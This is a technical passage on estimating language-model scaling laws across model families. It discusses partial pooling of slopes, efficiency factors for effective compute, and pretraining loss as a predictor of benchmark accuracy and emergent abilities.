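Researchers have tested the same idea on pretraining loss, which is smoother than accuracy. In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024) collected data on 485 pretrained models from more than 40 families and fitted over 1,000 scaling laws. They used the same formula as Hoffmann and colleagues, with a term A / Nᵃ for parameters and another for tokens. The fitted constants often differed greatly between families, which would seem to imply that each new family needs its own law.

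They then fixed A and a at values published for other models and fitted only the remaining constants to each family. For OLMo, an open family from the Allen Institute for AI, checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model were enough to predict the 7-billion-parameter model's loss with an error below 1%. These values failed for OPT, an older Meta family. Predictions for its 175-billion-parameter model were off by 37% when based on a model with 8.7 billion parameters, by 25% when based on one with 13 billion, and by 15% when based on one with 30 billion.

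For comparison, assuming that the target is no better than the best smaller model gives an average error of 18% across the families. Choshen and colleagues estimate that a scaling law's error is typically 4% at best, because retraining the same design from a different random start can change the loss by up to 3.5%. Borrowing therefore worked about as well as possible for OLMo. For OPT, its error exceeded the 18% baseline average unless the starting model was already large.

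The constants can differ so much while predictions agree because errors in A and a can offset each other. The refitted Chinchilla law has A = 482 and a = 0.348, which gives a parameter term of 0.356 for a model with one billion parameters. An invented pair, A = 400 and a = 0.339, gives the same figure. At ten billion parameters the two pairs give 0.160 and 0.163, although their values of A differ by a fifth. Choshen and colleagues found this pattern in their fits, where A plotted against a falls close to a straight line. Three combinations of the five constants account for 99.5% of the variation between families. On an accuracy curve, errors in position and slope can offset each other in the same way if a family's models cover only a short stretch of the curve.

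Choshen and colleagues also checked whether researchers can spot models that spoil a fit. They left out each model size in turn, predicted it from the rest, and identified the size that was hardest to predict. In 58% of cases, removing that size from the fit worsened the forecast of the largest model more than removing any other size did. This is a reason not to drop a model such as LLaMA-7B only because it lies far from the line. They recommend using more models instead, with five as a safe number, and adding checkpoints saved during training. Checkpoints add points to a sparse family, but they vary the number of tokens at a fixed size, so they don't give the slope between models of different sizes.

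In an earlier study, *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023) predicted benchmark results across families, using 56,143 BIG-bench results from 51 models in six families. They trained a small neural network to predict each score from the model's family, number of parameters, task and number of worked examples in the prompt. When they held out results at random, the network explained over 95% of the variation in scores. That test is easy because the training data may contain the same model on the same task with one more example in the prompt. When they held out all the results of certain families on certain tasks, the network explained 86%.

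Pooling helped most where data were scarce. For Gopher, Ye and colleagues explained 74% of the variation with a predictor trained only on Gopher's results and 87% with one trained on all six families. The predictor was a neural network with no fixed curve or common slope, so the gain shows that the families share patterns, but not that their widths are equal. The network also took parameter counts instead of compute as input, a limitation they acknowledge.

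Recent work tests predictions further from the training data. *MODELLENS* (Cai, Mo and colleagues, 2026) learns a function of model size and architecture family from 1.62 million leaderboard results and holds out 375 models by release date. Splitting by date is a demanding test for any law that gives each family its own position, because training recipes improve over time. However, *MODELLENS* ranks models, and doubling the width of every curve would leave the ranking unchanged, so the ranking does not test transition widths.

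*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) instead gets more information from each family by measuring the same models with different amounts of help on the benchmark questions. It fits accuracy as a single surface over model capability and hint strength, using six parameters per family, compared with 42 to 102 if each slice is fitted separately. In many cases, the hinted scores determine a family's accuracy curve when the ordinary scores alone can't. This suits families such as Pythia, whose models score near chance on MMLU, but it assumes that the surface keeps its shape as the hints are removed.

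### Partial pooling

Partial pooling lies between separate fits and a shared-slope fit. It assumes that the true slopes vary around a common mean μ with standard deviation τ, and it draws each family's estimate towards that mean. For a family with its own fitted slope b and standard error e, the estimate is

w · b + (1 − w) · μ, with w = τ² / (τ² + e²).

A family with many models over a wide range of compute has a small e, so its estimate stays close to its own data. The estimate for a family with few models moves most of the way to the mean. As τ approaches zero, the method becomes a shared-slope fit, and as τ grows very large, it becomes separate fits.

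The spread τ has to be estimated from the data. The observed variance of the fitted slopes is roughly τ² plus the average of e², so subtracting the average of e² gives τ². For the separate fits to LLaMA and Qwen1.5, τ is 0.30 and the mean slope is 1.20. LLaMA's standard error of 0.31 is about equal to τ, so its slope moves halfway to the mean, from 1.55 to 1.37, and its width rises from 2.8 to 3.2 OOMs. Qwen1.5's standard error is only 0.046, so its width stays at 4.3 OOMs.

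If μ and τ are known, the typical error of the partially pooled slope is τe / √(τ² + e²), which is smaller than both e and τ. The table shows the typical error in logits per OOM when τ is 0.3.

| Standard error of the family's own slope | Separate fit | Shared slope | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.28 |

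Partial pooling improves most on the better of the two extremes, separate fits and a shared slope, when e and τ are about equal. A separate fit is nearly as good for a well-measured family, and a shared slope is nearly as good for a family with two neighbouring sizes. Partial pooling is most useful for a collection that contains both kinds of family, like the one used in Sloth.

It also gives an interval that better reflects the uncertainty about a new family. If the family has only one model, its slope can't be estimated separately, so the estimate is μ, as in a shared-slope fit. But the interval now includes the spread between families. With a mean of 1.2 and a τ of 0.3, 95% of families have slopes between about 0.6 and 1.8, which correspond to widths of 2.4 to 7.3 OOMs. The shared-slope interval for the width of LLaMA and Qwen1.5 was 3.3 to 5.0 OOMs.

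In practice μ and τ are uncertain too, and two families are too few to estimate τ well. The slopes of LLaMA and Qwen1.5 are compatible with a τ of zero and with one several times larger than 0.3. With 20 families, the standard deviation of the fitted slopes would have a standard error of about 16%, and subtracting the noise in those slopes to estimate τ would add more uncertainty. If the estimate of τ is zero by chance, the method becomes a shared-slope fit and its intervals are too narrow.

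Partial pooling assumes that a researcher has no reason, before seeing a family's scores, to expect its slope to be above or below the mean. Token counts can be such a reason. If Sloth's separate effects are real, a family with a fixed token count has a different expected slope in compute from one that keeps 20 tokens per parameter, and a common mean would pull both slopes in the wrong direction. Letting μ depend on how tokens grow with compute would fix this. The families' positions should stay free, because treating them as random draws, as in Hamaker and Grasman's simulations, would let some of the between-family trend back into the slopes.

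## Effective compute as a corrected axis

Shared-slope fits and Sloth correct for efficiency by giving each family's curve its own position. Effective compute moves this correction to the axis. It is training compute multiplied by an efficiency factor, chosen so that models with equal effective compute should be equally capable. On a logarithmic axis, the factor adds a constant:

x_eff = log₁₀ C + a,

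where a is the base-10 logarithm of the factor. A family that needs only a quarter of the reference family's compute has a factor of 4 and an a of 0.6, so all its points move 0.6 OOM to the right. With the right factors, every family's points fall on the reference family's curve.

The correction moves all the models in a family by the same distance, so it can change the width of a curve fitted across families but not the width of a family's own curve.

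### Factors by year and by family

A researcher can let the factor depend only on a model's release date:

a = r(Y − Y₀),

where Y is the release year, Y₀ is a reference year and r is the growth of efficiency in OOMs per year. This takes one number for the whole pool, and it gives a factor to any new model whose date is known. But two models released together get the same factor, however different their recipes are. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, mention that OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. A release-year factor would leave almost all of that 0.7 OOM gap in place.

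The alternative is a separate factor for each family. Effective compute then adds something new only if the factors come from data other than the benchmark being fitted. Factors estimated from that benchmark give the same result as a shared-slope fit. For LLaMA and Qwen1.5 on MMLU, the shared-slope fit gave an efficiency offset of 0.58 OOM. Moving Qwen1.5 to the right by that amount and fitting one line to all eleven models gives the same slope of 1.10 and width of 4.0 OOMs.

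### Estimating the rate from loss

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated a release-year factor from pretraining loss. They started with the loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues and replaced N and D with effective parameters and effective data, which grow exponentially with the release year even if N and D stay fixed. If parameter efficiency doubles every T_N months and data efficiency every T_D months, effective compute doubles every T months, where

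1 / T = 1 / T_N + 1 / T_D.

For instance, doubling times of 24 and 12 months would combine into one of 8 months.

"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" collects results on three standard text datasets for 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023. It compares about 90 versions of the formula by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its loss from the rest. In the preferred version, the compute needed to reach a given loss halves every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3), so r is 0.43 OOMs a year (0.25 to 0.80). Combining the ten best versions gives a similar central estimate of 7.8 months, but a much wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

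These estimates are now mainly of historical interest, since the data end in 2023. The effects of compute and algorithms are also hard to separate, even with more data of the same kind, because developers increased compute and improved their algorithms at the same time. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites Parker Whitfill's argument that correcting for this correlation may reduce the total estimated progress about tenfold. Spread over nine years, a tenfold reduction would lower r by about 0.1. The estimated progress also includes improvements in data quality, which Ho and colleagues (2024) couldn't distinguish from better use of the same data.

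MMLU is a small independent check on this estimate of r, which doesn't use any MMLU scores. Qwen1.5 came out a year after LLaMA, so the factor moves it 0.43 OOM to the right, fairly close to the 0.58 from the shared-slope fit. The scatter around a single line through the eleven models then falls from 0.40 to 0.22 logits, which is practically the same as with a shared slope. The width changes only from 4.0 to 3.9 OOMs, because the two families have nearly the same average compute.

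The factor closes much less of the gap for BLOOM, which was 2.0 OOMs behind LLaMA's curve. By calendar year, BLOOM-176B (2022) is one year older than LLaMA (2023), so it moves 0.43 OOM to the left. The exact release dates are about seven months apart, which would reduce the shift to 0.25 OOM. Even with the larger shift, the scatter of the pool with BLOOM falls only from 0.87 to 0.60 logits. The width falls from 5.1 to 3.6 OOMs, and its interval, which had no upper limit, becomes 2.4 to 7.0 OOMs.

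### Estimating the rate from benchmarks

Loss on a text collection may miss improvements that matter for benchmarks, such as training on the test task. Ho and colleagues (2025) therefore estimated efficiency from benchmark scores. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into one capability number per model. Each benchmark has an S-curve in capability, with its own difficulty and slope. They then assumed that

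capability = k ln C + b,

where b measures the quality of a model's recipe. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb / k).

In three families whose models share a recipe, the estimated slope k was 0.18 for LLaMA, 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1, with an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year. With the average k, this means efficiency grew by a factor of about 6 a year, or 0.77 OOMs. Across the three families and their intervals, the factor ranges from 1 (no progress) to 50, mostly because k is so uncertain. Llama 3.1 alone gives about 20, and no clear reason was found for its low slope.

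*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists two other estimates that cover all of model development instead of pretraining alone. Whitfill and colleagues (2025) put the gain at 3.5 times a year, and Anson Ho put it at 10 times a year in a February 2026 article. Cunningham and colleagues use a factor of 3 in their own calculations and warn that compute estimates for models released since 2024 are uncertain. This makes recent efficiency gains hard to measure, because an error in a model's compute estimate directly changes its estimated efficiency.

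### Why the corrected transition is often wider

Removing differences between families can make a transition look wider. If later models are both larger and more efficient, part of the rise in accuracy along the physical axis comes from better recipes. The effective axis counts these gains as extra compute, so the same rise in accuracy covers a longer distance.

Ho and colleagues (2025) estimated a slope k of 0.22 when they pooled all models with known compute, regardless of family or date, compared with 0.168 within families. They describe the difference as a bias, because recipe improvements make compute look more productive than it is. When they fitted compute and release date together, they found an efficiency gain of about 20-fold a year, which implies a k of about 0.12 given their estimate of Δb. In their model, a benchmark's transition width in OOMs is inversely proportional to k,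 so a transition that is 2 OOMs wide in the pooled fit is 2.6 OOMs wide at the within-family slope and 3.6 OOMs wide after adjusting for release date.

The last two widths differ because the effects of compute and date are hard to separate. The within-family slope is based on three families from one developer, while the regression on date has to estimate separate effects for two quantities that rose together.

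The table shows how the corrected width changes with the annual efficiency gain, r. It assumes that a line through successive leading models gives a width of 1.8 OOMs in physical compute, and that compute grows by a factor of 4.1 (0.61 OOMs) a year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues cite for notable models. By the formula W / (1 + g), the corrected width is 1.8 × (1 + r / 0.61).

| Estimate of efficiency growth | Factor per year | r (OOMs per year) | Width in effective compute (OOMs) |
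|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024), lower limit | 1.8 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| Ho and colleagues (2024), central | 2.7 | 0.43 | 3.1 |
| Ho and colleagues (2024), upper limit | 6.3 | 0.80 | 4.2 |
| Whitfill and colleagues (2025) | 3.5 | 0.54 | 3.4 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), central | 6 | 0.77 | 4.1 |
| Anson Ho (2026) | 10 | 1.00 | 4.7 |

The corrected width ranges from 2.5 to 4.7 OOMs, and the usual interval around a fitted line would include none of this uncertainty. The uncertainty affects a forecast of the whole field only if a trend changes. As long as compute and efficiency keep growing at these rates, every row in the table gives a transition time of 2.9 years. If compute growth fell by half while efficiency growth continued, the transition would take 4.5 years at the lowest r and 3.6 years at the highest.

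Correcting for efficiency narrows the fitted transition when older, less efficient families have more compute, as in the pool with BLOOM. It can also narrow a curve fitted to accuracies by removing horizontal scatter between families, but a release-year factor removes only the part of that scatter that follows release date. In the earlier example with a true width of 1 OOM, a scatter of 0.5 OOM and a g of 0.7, the accuracy fit on physical compute gave the right width only because the steepening from the trend and the flattening from the scatter cancelled out. If the trend follows release date, a perfect release-year factor removes only the steepening, so the fitted width rises to 1.6 OOM. A separate factor for each family would remove both effects.

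### Gains that grow with compute

All these corrections assume that a better training method shifts the whole curve sideways by a fixed distance. Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption by training small models. They measure one method's advantage over another as a compute-equivalent gain, f(C). If the old method reaches some loss with compute C, the new one reaches the same loss with C / f(C). A single efficiency factor is enough only if f(C) is the same at every C.

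The study compared transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs (long short-term memory networks) with 1.6 to 20.5 million, all trained on the same web text, with the learning rate tuned separately for each design. All the families discussed so far are transformers. The LSTM, a common design before the transformer, reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory. The study subtracted an estimated minimum loss of 1.9 from the best results and fitted a power law in compute to the remainder.

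The exponent was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so each tenfold increase in compute reduces the remaining loss by 19% for the transformer and 14% for the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a remaining loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. Extrapolating to 2017 compute levels gives the transformer a gain of about 77-fold. The statistical estimate of Ho and colleagues (2024) is 7.2-fold, with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7, and hardly changes with compute.

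These exponents determine how the slope changes. Two networks have the same loss when

A_T · C_T^(−0.093) = A_L · C_L^(−0.067),

where T stands for the transformer and L for the LSTM. Taking logarithms gives

log₁₀ C_T = 0.72 · log₁₀ C_L + constant,

since 0.067 / 0.093 is 0.72. If accuracy on a benchmark depends only on loss, a transition that takes 3 OOMs of compute for LSTMs takes 2.2 OOMs for transformers. A constant factor can align the midpoints of the two curves, but their 10% and 90% points will then be 0.4 OOM apart. To align the whole curves, the correction would have to stretch the axis as well as shift it.

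The width in effective compute then depends on the reference method. A transition 3 OOMs wide in transformer compute is 4.2 OOMs wide in LSTM compute for the same models and scores. Rates of progress also depend on the reference method. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers that use a mixture of experts, a design that activates only part of the network for each token. The efficiency of this series grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but doesn't grow relative to ordinary transformers, because the mixture of experts gives a constant gain of about 2x over them.

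The evidence comes from very small models. Estimated as 6ND, the compute of the largest transformer runs was about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, nearly five orders of magnitude below the 1.3 × 10²² FLOP to which Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate for 2023. At that level, they estimate that all the innovations they include give a total gain of 3,360 times over LSTMs, or about 2.1 times a year since 2012. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, with the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP held fixed, the total could be as low as 485 or as high as 35,860. Better tuning might also improve how LSTMs scale, since researchers have studied LSTM scaling much less than transformer scaling.

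For a pool of modern families, the more relevant comparison is between old and new transformers. Gundlach and colleagues reversed four changes made since 2017: activation function, normalisation, positional encoding and learning-rate schedule. The exponent fell only from 0.093 to 0.089, which would widen a 3-OOM transition by about 0.1 OOM. For these changes, a constant shift is a good approximation.

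The size of that shift still has to come from comparing complete recipes, because the gains of individual changes don't simply multiply. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the modern transformer should be 21.7 times as efficient as the LSTM at a total loss of 5.3, but the measured gain was 7.9. A factor calculated from published gains for individual techniques would be 0.44 OOM too large in this case.

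How developers divide compute between parameters and text can also change the curve's slope. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most additional compute into parameters, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues later recommended increasing parameters and tokens about equally. Gundlach and colleagues calculate the gain from switching to the later rule and find that it grows at large scale. They used the original Chinchilla constants; with the refitted ones, the gain rises from a factor of 2.2 at 10²² FLOP to 7.8 at 10²⁴. Over that range, a family that followed the older rule would gain only 0.73 OOM of well-allocated compute for each OOM of actual compute, so a transition 3 OOM wide in well-allocated compute would be 4.1 OOM wide in actual compute. Few families follow either rule exactly, and GPT-3 doesn't follow the older one because its token count is fixed.

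All the models in the experiments learned from the same text, so the experiments don't test the effect of training data. Data are probably the main reason families of similar architecture differ in efficiency, so it is unknown whether those differences amount to a constant shift. The historical data don't settle this either. In the comparison by Ho and colleagues (2024), versions with exponents that change over time predicted held-out losses almost as well as the preferred version. Ho and colleagues (2025) also considered whether progress changes k, but had too few leading models at different levels of compute to test it.

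Cunningham and colleagues discuss what scale dependence would mean for future progress. The usual model multiplies algorithmic efficiency A by training compute T to get capability. They consider the results of Gundlach and colleagues conclusive evidence against it, which seems too strong for an extrapolation from such small models. As an extreme alternative, they propose

capability = min(A, T) · T.

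Here, better algorithms help only when there is enough compute to use them. Capability rises by two OOMs per OOM of compute while T is below A, and by one OOM once T is above A. If accuracy follows an S-curve in the logarithm of capability, a transition that takes 3 OOMs of compute when T is above A takes 1.5 when T is below A. Raising A extends the steeper part of the capability curve to higher compute and leaves the curve below the old A unchanged, so shifting the whole curve sideways cannot describe the improvement.

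They also suggest an alternative explanation, that developers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected to have more compute each year and had little reason to look for methods suited to small budgets. If compute stopped growing, research might turn towards methods for small budgets, and the past relation between efficiency and scale would then be a poor guide to how future recipes shift the curve.

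### Different offsets on different benchmarks

A single correction factor per family also has to apply to every benchmark. In Ruan and colleagues' data, Qwen1.5-0.5B was trained with 7.2 × 10²¹ FLOP and Pythia-6.9B with 1.2 × 10²², about 1.7 times as much. The Qwen model scores higher than the Pythia model on MMLU (39% against 26%) but lower on HellaSwag (49% against 67%).

Suppose accuracy on each benchmark rises with effective compute along the same curve for both families. To explain the MMLU scores, the Qwen model must have more effective compute than the Pythia model, so its factor relative to Pythia must be above 1.7. To explain the HellaSwag scores, it must have less, so the factor must be below 1.7. No single factor satisfies both conditions, whatever the widths of the curves.

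The general law that Ruan and colleagues propose makes clear when one factor would be enough. It describes a model by several capability measures instead of one. For each measure, a family has a slope θ, the gain from an extra OOM of compute, and an intercept ν, which depends on the recipe. A benchmark weights these measures by some set of numbers w. If two families share the same slopes, their efficiency offset on that benchmark is

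offset = w · (ν₁ − ν₂) / (w · θ),

where the dots mean multiplying measure by measure and adding up. The offset is the same for every choice of w only if ν₁ − ν₂ is a multiple of θ. In other words, a better recipe must improve the different skills in the same proportions as more compute does.

Suppose an extra order of magnitude (OOM) of compute adds one unit each of knowledge and commonsense, while a new recipe adds 0.5 units of knowledge and removes 0.2 units of commonsense. The recipe's effective-compute offset is then 0.5 OOM on a pure knowledge test, −0.2 OOM on a pure commonsense test and 0.15 OOM on an even mixture. Using the 0.15 OOM offset for every test would give an error of 0.35 OOM on each pure test.

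More recent models also specialise. Ho and colleagues (2025) compared actual scores with those predicted by their single capability number. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which tests image understanding. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. A factor based on general capability would therefore place a family too low on the compute axis for some benchmarks and too high for others.

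The effect on a pooled width also depends on the benchmark. If newer, larger models have trained more on multiple-choice questions, their offsets steepen the pooled curve on MMLU but may hardly affect the one on HellaSwag. Applying the same release-year factor to both would overcorrect HellaSwag and make its transition look too wide.

### Testing factors on held-out data

A researcher could avoid this problem by estimating the factors from the benchmark being fitted. But then a tighter fit is no longer evidence that the factors are right, because free offsets can only reduce the scatter. Consider n models from f families. If the families don't differ at all and the scatter is pure noise, adding f − 1 offsets still reduces the sum of squared distances from the line by an average share of

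(f − 1) / (n − 2).

For 77 models from 21 families, as in Ruan and colleagues' collection, that is 27%. Dividing the sum of squared residuals by the remaining degrees of freedom, as in the scatter values given for LLaMA and Qwen1.5, corrects for this on average. A plot that shows the points close to a curve does not include this correction.

The problem is worst if each model has its own factor. Cunningham and colleagues note that researchers usually calculate algorithmic efficiency as the part of capability that compute doesn't explain. If a researcher does this for every model on one benchmark, effective compute becomes accuracy on a different scale. The researcher must also assume a slope to convert each vertical gap into a horizontal shift, and the corrected plot will then have that slope. Assuming a width of 2 OOMs puts every point exactly on a curve 2 OOMs wide, and assuming 5 OOMs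 gives an equally exact fit to a curve 5 OOMs wide. Family factors avoid this only because a single slope still has to fit the models within each family.

Testing the factor requires data that were not used to set it. For example, one can estimate a family's factor from its smaller models and predict the larger ones, as Maia Polo and colleagues did with Sloth's family positions. A release-year factor is most naturally tested by fitting it to older models and applying it to newer ones. The leave-one-out test of Ho and colleagues (2024) is easier to pass, because other models from the same paper, with nearly the same recipe and date, can remain in the data.

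Another way is to hold out the benchmark. The factor of 0.43 OOMs a year passed such a test on LLaMA and Qwen1.5, although with only two families it could have passed by luck. A factor fitted on one benchmark can fail on another, as it would for Qwen1.5-0.5B and BLOOM, because the offset between them has opposite signs on HellaSwag and MMLU. A factor from HellaSwag would move the Qwen model 0.3 OOM to the left. On MMLU, this would increase its lead over BLOOM-176B from at least 1.7 OOMs to at least 2.0 and make the pooled fit worse than with no correction.

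Factors based on many benchmarks need the same care. Ho and colleagues (2025) based their capability numbers on 38 benchmarks, including MMLU, so a researcher using them to correct the MMLU axis should first recalculate them without MMLU. The researcher may also have to remove closely related benchmarks, because a family that trained heavily on multiple-choice questions will have an advantage on all tests in that format.

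## Pretraining loss as the axis

An efficiency factor estimates how efficiently a family's training recipe uses compute. Pretraining loss measures part of this directly, on ordinary text instead of benchmark questions. If two families reach different losses with the same compute but have the same accuracy at any given loss, their accuracy curves are separate on a compute axis but coincide on a loss axis, with no need to estimate an offset.

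### From compute to loss, and from loss to accuracy

A loss axis divides the prediction into two steps. In the first, the number of parameters N and training tokens D give the loss L, usually through the Chinchilla formula of Hoffmann and colleagues. In the second, loss gives accuracy. With p again standing for rescaled accuracy, the S-curve becomes

logit(p) = δ · (L₅₀ − L),

where L₅₀ is the loss at which p reaches 50% and δ is the slope in logits per unit of loss. The usual unit is the nat. At a loss of 2 nats, a model typically gives the correct next token a probability of e⁻², or about 14%. The transition width is now 4.39 / δ nats instead of a number of OOMs.

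The first step accounts for any difference between families that affects accuracy only through the loss. The clearest case is the split of compute between parameters and tokens. If researchers measure the loss, the first step also accounts for the effects of a better architecture, optimiser or learning rate. The advantage from training on the test task stays in the second step, because practice with multiple-choice questions can raise a benchmark score while barely changing the loss on general text.

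Researchers often have no measured loss, so they calculate one from N and D using constants fitted to another developer's models. This inferred loss corrects only for differences in how models split compute between parameters and tokens. With the refitted Chinchilla constants, BLOOM-176B and LLaMA-30B both have an inferred loss of 2.00 nats, although BLOOM used 1.4 times as much compute. LLaMA-30B scores 28 points higher than BLOOM on MMLU, and Qwen1.5-0.5B outscores BLOOM despite a much worse inferred loss of 2.33. No curve in which the score falls as inferred loss rises can therefore pass through all three models.

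Inferred loss is a relabelled compute axis, since each value corresponds to one amount of well-allocated compute. The earlier correction for LLaMA's and Qwen1.5's allocation penalties amounted to calculating each model's loss and converting it back into well-allocated compute.

### Finnveden's extrapolations from GPT-3

*Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (Finnveden, 2020) is an early use of the two steps and shows how much the results depend on that conversion. It estimates how much compute GPT-3's successors would need to come close to the maximum score on the benchmarks in the GPT-3 paper. OpenAI had trained all eight GPT-3 models on 300 billion tokens, far more than the scaling laws of the time recommended for the small ones. This extra training raised the small models' scores, so a plot against model size would understate how much well-trained models gain as they get larger.

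Finnveden instead plotted accuracy against the logarithm of each model's measured validation loss, grouping the benchmarks into 11 categories. Accuracy was rescaled to run from guessing to an assumed maximum, which is about 5% above human performance where a human score exists. The average gives every category equal weight. Averaging over individual benchmarks would have made the final rise sharper, because GPT-3 improved suddenly at arithmetic, which has ten benchmarks, while a typical category has between four and five.

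To convert losses into compute, Finnveden used a formula for loss in terms of N and D that Kaplan and colleagues had published earlier in 2020, and chose the N and D that minimise compute (6ND) at each loss. At GPT-3's measured loss, this gives about a sixth of the compute that OpenAI used. Near-maximum scores appeared to require at least about 3 OOMs more compute than GPT-3, and were more likely than not to be achievable with 5 to 6 OOMs more.

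Finnveden states the method's main assumption, which is that small models trained on a lot of text are not systematically better or worse at the benchmarks than large models trained on little text with the same loss. If this is false, the method fails. The conversion to compute adds more uncertainty. A second set of constants in the same paper by Kaplan and colleagues raises the compute estimates by a factor of two to five, without changing the scores or the curves on the loss axis. A constant factor would only move the transition along the compute axis, but a factor that rose from two to five between the bottom and the top of a curve would also widen the transition by 0.4 OOM.

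A little over a year later, Finnveden tested the trend with Google's PaLM. *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (2022) kept the curves fitted to GPT-3 alone and added PaLM's scores. Google hadn't reported a comparable loss, so Finnveden estimated PaLM's position on the axis from its size and token count, using Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law. PaLM's average score over all categories was on the trend. Its score was above the curve for SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, and below the curves for question answering and sentence completion.

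This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the GPT-3 models' losses were measured and PaLM's was inferred. GPT-3's largest model did slightly worse than the scaling law predicted, so its loss is too high relative to PaLM's. This makes the gap between them look larger on the loss axis than the gap between the two largest GPT-3 models, although it is smaller in compute (0.9 OOM compared with 1.1). Finnveden also expected two years of better algorithms to lift PaLM above the curve, so a result on the trend could be slightly disappointing.

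By then the Chinchilla results had replaced the conversion. One commenter on the post overlaid charts from the Chinchilla paper and, using no new benchmark scores, estimated that performance which needed 10²⁷ FLOP under the older scaling rule would need only 10²⁵ under the new one. Finnveden replied that the comparison left out an adjustment in the 2020 extrapolations, which had already assumed that training text would grow faster than the older rule recommended.

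An attempt to redo the calculation properly then ran into a problem of units. The Chinchilla formula has a minimum loss of 1.69, whereas Finnveden had seen estimates of about 0.7 for ideal text prediction. Another commenter pointed out that the Chinchilla figure is in nats per token, and a token covers several characters. To compare models with different tokenizers, which are the programs that cut text into tokens, researchers convert to bits per byte:

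bits per byte = nats per token / (ln 2 × bytes per token).

A loss of 2.0 nats per token is 0.67 bits per byte if the tokenizer averages 4.3 bytes per token, and 0.82 if it averages 3.5. Two models with the same loss per token can therefore differ considerably in how well they predict the same text.

In 2023 Finnveden redrew the graphs with an inferred Chinchilla loss on the axis. The same GPT-3 and PaLM scores now implied faster progress, because the Chinchilla law gives a lower loss than the older law for the same compute. The GPT-3 models could be placed on this axis either by putting their N and D straight into the Chinchilla formula or by putting their measured losses through the older law first. When the results were expressed as compute, the two methods agreed for mid-sized models but differed by a factor of about 4 for the smallest and 1.6 for the largest. The choice of method changes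 the distance between the smallest and largest models by 0.4 OOM if both differences go in the same direction, and by 0.8 OOM if they go in opposite directions.

### Loss thresholds

Finnveden had to assume that models with equal loss perform equally well. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* tested this assumption by training its own models on a single mixture of English and Chinese text, with one tokenizer and one architecture. It trained three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on up to 3 trillion tokens and evaluated a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens. It also trained 28 more models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on between 33 and 500 billion tokens, using a learning-rate schedule suited to each model's token count.

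The tests covered 12 datasets, six in English and six in Chinese. Plotted against loss, checkpoints of the three large models fall on the same curve. The 28 smaller models also largely share one curve per task, whatever their size and token count. This is good evidence that the first step accounts for the split between parameters and tokens, since the models reached similar losses with quite different combinations of the two.

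On eight of the tasks, accuracy improved steadily as the loss fell from its highest values. On the other four, MMLU, C-Eval (a Chinese collection of exam questions), GSM8K and a Chinese translation of GSM8K, accuracy stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then climbed. The shared threshold is surprising, because two of these tasks are multiple-choice exams and two require a worked-out number. The researchers suggest that the four tasks have a threshold because they are harder. RACE, a reading test with a format similar to MMLU's, has no threshold.

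One objection to such thresholds is that accuracy does not measure partial progress toward the right answer. The study also plotted the probability that models gave to the correct option on MMLU and C-Eval, which started to rise at about the same loss. The Brier score, which averages the squared errors of the predicted probabilities, improved earlier. But it was still above 0.75, the value for giving all four options equal probability, so the early improvement came from models becoming less confident in wrong answers.

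The study defines an ability as emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. This definition sets where a transition starts but not how wide it is, because any curve that rises once loss falls below the threshold would satisfy it.

A check on LLaMA used losses and scores read from published charts for six question-answering and commonsense tasks. Most points from the four sizes lie on one curve per task. However, during roughly the first tenth of its training, LLaMA-65B did worse than smaller models at the same loss, possibly because the published curves were smoothed. LLaMA's sizes share nearly the same data, so this check supports a common curve within a family. The paper warns that losses from different training corpora are not directly comparable, so the value of 2.2 doesn't carry over to another family.

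### Predictions within one recipe

Later in 2024, two studies used the loss axis to make predictions. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) used checkpoints of the 3, 7 and 13 billion parameter models of OpenLLaMA V1, an open reproduction of LLaMA. On MMLU and GSM8K, checkpoints of all three sizes again fell on the same curve when plotted against loss. They still did after fine-tuning on the task, which moved the threshold to a higher loss by about the same amount for every size.

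Snell and colleagues described each curve with a line that stays flat at chance and then rises from a bend:

accuracy = A · max(T − L, 0) + B.

Here B is the chance level, A is the slope after the bend, and T is the loss at which the bend occurs. T rose as they used more examples for fine-tuning. They fitted that relation and extrapolated it down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt to forecast T for models that had not been fine-tuned. The forecast needed only models that still scored at chance with an ordinary prompt.

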